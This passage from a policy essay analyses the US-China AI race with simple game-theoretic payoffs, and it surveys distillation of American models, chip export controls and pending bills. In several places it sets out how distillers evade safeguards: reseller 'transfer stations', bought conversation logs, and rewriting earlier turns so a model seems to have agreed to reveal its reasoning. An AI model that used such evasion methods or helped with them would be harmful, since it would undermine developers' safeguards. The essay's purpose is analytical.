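which requires q to be at least 32%. Inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a violation, though at that level a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

The bargain becomes harder the more decisive the governments think a lead would be. If both valued strategic control twice as much, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 32% to 50% under Gan's formulas. Each government would also pay more for monitoring, because a race would be worse for it, but not enough to make up the difference. The pause in Gan's example would stop being worthwhile after about 11 months instead of 18.9. These payoffs are invented, and different ones could change the timing a good deal.

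### How a false belief starts a race

The original two-player game shows how little fear it takes to end a waiting game. With a delay of four months, copying a rival that develops brings 11 and developing alongside it brings 8. Now let a government believe that there is a probability p that its rival's lead will prove decisive, and that this would cost it D. It values copying at

11 - pD,

and so prefers to develop as soon as pD exceeds 3. If it rates a lasting defeat as a loss of 100, it needs to believe only that the chance is above 3%.

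When both governments believe this, each develops AI regardless of what the other does, and each gets 8. If one had led and the other had copied, the leader would have received 10 and the copier 11. The result is the same even if the true probability is zero, because governments act on what they believe.

The belief can even make both sides develop something that neither would otherwise want. In the table, developing a capability that was useful for only 12 months always lost money, so nobody did it. Suppose each government thinks there is a 4% chance that a sole leader gains 100 and its rival loses 100. Each now expects 2 instead of -2 from developing alone. If its rival develops, a government still expects -4 from developing too, but now expects -5 from copying, so both develop and each loses 4.

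If only one government believes that arriving second is too late, the two need not race. That government develops frontier AI at once, while the other, which sees no special danger in being four months late, does better by copying the result. This describes the United States and China between 2022 and 2026 fairly well.

The idea of a decisive lead became influential in Washington under President Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to think that human-level AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. They restricted chip exports to keep China from getting there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same case in 2024 in Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, writing that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military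 advantage". Soon afterwards he started an investment fund that holds mainly energy, chip and data-centre companies. The belief has been less uniform under President Trump, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea that human-level AI is imminent a distraction.

Beijing's public documents suggest a different view. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, inventions a country can profit from without being first. The AI Plus programme doesn't mention human-level AI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop it. Public plans are weak evidence, since a government that meant to win such a race might not announce it. It is more telling that, according to Transformer, the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which any serious state project would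 need to do.

A leader that believes its lead is decisive can still draw a doubtful follower into a race, because the follower may conclude that the leader intends to use that lead against it. In the game with a four-month delay, copying stops being worthwhile once the follower's expected loss while behind rises from 0.5 a month to more than 1.25. Export controls and official talk of dominance both raise this expected loss. Arbel and Tokson call this situation a security dilemma, in which each side takes the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

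There are already signs that the Chinese government may also have stopped thinking it safe to come second. China's costly effort to make its own chips is partly a response to American export controls. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If Beijing ordered companies to hand over their chips to a national project, that would be the clearest sign yet.

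## Measures against copying and the follower's answers

A leader that doesn't want to be copied can make copying more expensive (raising k in the two-player game), make the copier wait longer (raising L), or reduce what the copier can do with the result (lowering the follower's v). By early December 2026, American companies had made distillation harder and Washington had restricted the chips that Chinese laboratories can rent abroad, but Congress had not yet passed any of the main bills on either subject.

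### Raising the cost of copying

A distiller needs many answers, so companies look for customers who request more than their accounts would suggest. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Anthropic bans the accounts it catches and blocks the internet addresses of particular organisations, according to Tom's Hardware. Distillers get around such checks through "transfer stations", resellers that pass on many customers' questions and hide where they come from. They can also buy records of conversations between legitimate customers and American models, which leaves no suspicious account to ban.

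Blocking the transfer stations also cuts off people who don't distil. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, notes that the presence of a transfer station doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. Some may be programmers in Shanghai who just want to use Claude.

The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on those answers learns less. A distiller that loses an account opens another, but one that doesn't notice the worse answers may spoil its own training data. The agencies concede that Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for signs of such defences. The method also harms customers who are wrongly flagged as distillers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million accounts, that 1,000 belong to distillers, and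 that its software catches 95% of those but wrongly flags one in 200 of the rest. The company would then give worse answers to 950 distillers and about 5,000 honest customers, who might never find out. Researchers who ask a model thousands of test questions would be at particular risk, because their traffic looks much like a distiller's.

American companies also reveal less of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's models now give only a summary of it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a further change in October that stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation. Without that limit, a distiller could rewrite the record so that the model seemed to have already agreed to show its reasoning. These changes also mean that honest customers can't check how the model reached an answer, and that some programmers may have to rewrite software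 that shortens or corrects old messages.

A distiller banned by one company can go to another, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected cases earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sharing helps each of them spot a campaign that uses several companies' models, but one company's mistake could then lock a customer out of all three. On 22 October two members of the House introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST, a federal standards agency, work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to a House committee.

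Sanctions would punish a laboratory after it had copied. The usual instrument is the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote in July that listing would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Zhou writes that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any of the Chinese open-weight companies over distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract capabilities and to consider sanctions against them. A House committee approved it unanimously in the spring, but in mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation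 Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

Washington has not yet sanctioned anyone for distillation, so nobody knows how well sanctions would work. A sanctioned laboratory would have more trouble buying American goods, but it could still publish its weights. Americans who use those weights might stop for fear of breaking the law. They would lose most from a complete ban on Chinese open-weight models, which CEPA says the White House was reportedly considering in the summer. Zhou found that by October Washington was relying on narrower measures, such as keeping Chinese models out of government purchases.

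### Making the copier wait

Better protection of weights would force thieves to resort to distillation or replication, which take longer. The laboratories still decide for themselves how well to guard their models. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want the Pentagon to use its purchasing power to influence those decisions. Their bill, introduced on 29 September and described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, covers companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million that spend heavily on AI research or use the models of a company that does. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff and protect weights, confirm this every 90 days, and report any acute threat to national security within 72 hours. The bill is with the Senate Armed Services Committee.

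A duty to report is weaker than a duty to reach a given level of security, since a company with poor protection could comply by reporting that it is poor. The Pentagon could then buy elsewhere, however. Ordinary customers would notice little. Most of the burden would fall on the laboratories' own researchers, who would find it harder to access the models they work on, and perhaps on foreign staff, if vetting made companies reluctant to hire them.

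Restricted release delays distillation in particular, because a laboratory can't train on answers it has no access to. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, it also left everyone else who had software to repair without the model.

### Limiting what a copy is good for

Chip controls make a copied model less useful to the follower, though they do not prevent the copying. A laboratory with few chips can serve fewer customers with the model and has less compute for the reinforcement learning that would improve it beyond the original. Anthropic adds that distillation itself takes some compute, so a chip shortage would hamper the copying too.

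American policy on chips has changed direction several times. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 deliveries.

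Chinese laboratories could rent advanced chips in other countries because the rules covered selling chips but not using them remotely. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that a supplier of American chips to a foreign data centre now needs an export licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. With 750 chips, Microsoft's 38-day training run for MAI-Base-2 would have taken more than two years. The limit therefore rules out training a flagship model in one such centre but still allows smaller work, such as fine-tuning.

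The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of smuggling, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Local companies there have to wait for a licence even if they have no Chinese customers. American cloud companies are exempt from this wait, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, so the rule gives Microsoft and Google an advantage over local competitors. Other customers may benefit from lower prices. The cost of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace their Chinese ones.

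Three bills would go further. They gained support after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it would be permanent. The act would also write limits on remote access into law. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and require foreign suppliers such as ASML to get American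 permission to service restricted machines in China.

### Evidence of an effect

Anthropic says its own safeguards sharply reduce what distillers collect. A Reuters report from late November offers some support for this from the Chinese side. The report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), said Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but was behind schedule, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Reuters attributed that reason to one unnamed person. The new chip rule can't have contributed much to the delay, since it had been in force for only a week. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model on which Z.ai based its previous release, and a training run of that size can be late for ordinary reasons.

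A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work too. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that the company then began to distil Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions looked like attractive substitutes. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic had protected themselves, but Moonshot lost only the difference between those two companies' models and the next best. A defence against distillation works only if nearly every leading company takes part, but a company whose own answers are safe has little commercial reason to care whether other companies' answers are.

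The number of attempts has not fallen. Anthropic attributed almost 29 million exchanges to Alibaba between late April and early June, more than it had reported for three laboratories combined in February. In September it attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot, about seven times as many as in February. These are Anthropic's own counts, as SCSP stresses. The increase could mean that Anthropic's accusations and bans deterred nobody, that it became better at detecting distillers, or that each answer had become less useful and distillers needed more of them.

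The chip rule is too new to have affected a model yet. Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. One person familiar with Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas chips, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian digest of other outlets' reports, says that Moonshot has already given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

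Kyle Chan expects safeguards against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on rented chips, because the safeguards hamper the fine-tuning used for intermediate releases. The chip limits would mostly affect the large base training runs used for flagship models. If he is right, the effects of the two measures will be easier to tell apart than one would expect given that they started at nearly the same time.

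### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. It also wants more money for enforcement and a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal. It gives no calculation for the length of the lead, but it cites a study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stronger restrictions.

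The formula for a steady lag gives a rough check. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implied, a ratio of 11 produces a lag of

ln 11 ÷ ln 13 = 0.93 years,

or about 11 months. A lag of 24 months would take a ratio of 13², or 169. Anthropic expects the ratio to rise, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A ratio of 50 would give 18 months. But China also has the foreign chips it has already bought, and Huawei is not its only chipmaker. Better-kept secrets would help the Americans as well, since effective compute includes the efficiency of methods.

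A lead of about a year is therefore plausible if the measures work, but a two-year lead would require nearly everything to go in America's favor. So far, the lag has been about half what the formula predicts. Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of the chip rules for how closely China follows. If ordinary replication explains much of China's closeness, the lag will stay below a year even if both loopholes are closed.

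These policies would benefit Anthropic commercially by weakening competitors that sell similar models for far less. Anthropic also makes a non-commercial argument for them, that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

Fedasiuk thinks Washington should sanction Chinese laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but not restrict distillation itself. He doesn't think a ban on distillation could be enforced, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also argues that requiring American companies to produce only models that nobody can distil would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer. Moonshot's change of teacher models fits his view that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress but not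 stop it.

Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies published a joint letter in the summer against a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed it days later. According to CEPA, the signatories want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying, without sweeping restrictions on distillation. Most of them stand to lose from such restrictions. Nvidia and Hugging Face, for example, gain business when people use open models. OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it accuses Chinese laboratories of free-riding on its closed models but also publishes some open weights.

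Much of this dispute depends on how the law would define an attack. A definition based on false accounts and evaded restrictions would cover the conduct Anthropic complains of without affecting most small developers. If the definition is based on extracting valuable capabilities, it could also cover an American start-up that trains a small model on answers it has paid for. MeriTalk uses this broader definition to describe the attacks targeted by the AI Cyber Defense Act, but the bill leaves the definition to NIST and industry. The largest laboratories would have an interest in keeping it broad.

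### How the follower can respond

Giving up is the least likely response. In the game with a four-month delay, a follower that goes without the capability while its rival has it loses 0.5 a month for 36 months, or 18 in total. Going without would be the better choice only if copying cost more than 32, over three times the cost of developing the capability. No Chinese laboratory has announced that it is giving up.

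Besides changing which models it distils, Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. The American rule also covers European data centres, so renting there may help only until those centres apply it.

Other developers are relying more on their own work. Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. In November it also released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that, Z.ai says, lets it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the chip shortage will have led to an efficient Chinese design, as earlier shortages did. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told VOA that 2027 will be critical because it will become clear then whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

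The Chinese government could also restrain its companies in return for concessions. An American official told Reuters that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments and defended distillation as standard practice. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show Beijing encouraging distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories. Beijing might therefore accept a rule against fake accounts but has little reason to accept one against distillation.

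China has so far mostly threatened retaliation. Its commerce ministry issued a warning in September, and in November its foreign ministry said that the chip rule violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures". China has acted on such threats before. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. China could also stop its laboratories from publishing their weights, but this would hurt American users of open models more than the American laboratories that complain about copying.

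### Whether protection provokes a race

CEPA argues that cutting authoritarian states off from American AI will convince them to develop frontier AI without American input. The game shows when this would happen. The table starts from a copying delay of four months and a copying cost of 3, and assumes that the leader develops the capability in any case.

| What changes | Follower gets by copying | Follower gets by developing | Follower's choice | Leader gets |
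|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 8 | Copies | 10 |
| Copying costs 7 | 7 | 8 | Develops | 8 |
| Copying takes 8 months | 7 | 8 | Develops | 8 |
| A chip shortage halves the value of any model to the follower | 3 | -1 | Copies | 10 |
| Copying takes 8 months and developing costs the follower 14 | 7 | 4 | Copies | 12 |

Measures that only make copying slower or more expensive can turn a follower that was content to copy into a competitor and leave the leader worse off. A chip shortage doesn't have this effect, because it reduces the value of a model the follower develops itself as much as that of a copy. If the shortage also makes development more expensive, the leader can delay copying for longer without starting a race. This supports Anthropic's case for restricting chips and copying at the same time. But the protection lasts only as long as the shortage. In the last row, the follower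 switches to developing once its own chip industry has brought the cost of development below 11.

With the same figures, a follower that can copy wants the leader to succeed, since it gets 11 from copying and nothing if nobody develops the capability. A follower that can neither copy nor develop the capability loses 18 when the leader succeeds, so sabotaging the leader's project would be worth up to 18 to it. Blocking every way for the follower to get the capability therefore removes its reason to want the leader to succeed.

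Chip controls offer some evidence on how China responds to being shut out, though people draw opposite lessons from it. The main commercial argument against the controls, which Huang repeated in testimony on 1 December, is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument that supporters of the controls still have to answer. Huang has an interest in making it because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but Chan's figures on Chinese chipmakers' growing market share also support his argument.

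Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls and would have pursued them anyway. It also quotes an executive of a large Chinese cloud company who denied that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 supports that reply, because it shows China choosing its own chips when American ones were available. The controls do not seem to have created China's wish for independence, but they gave its chipmakers customers that would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Chan expects the latest rule to widen the gap in models at first but make China harder to cut off later.

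Beijing's responses so far do not amount to a race for the frontier. In four years of chip controls, it has not pooled the country's compute, and its known retaliation has consisted of trade measures. But throughout that time Chinese laboratories could distil American models and rent American chips abroad, which was cheaper than racing. The American measures of autumn 2026 are the first serious attempt to block both routes at once, so China's earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do if they succeed.
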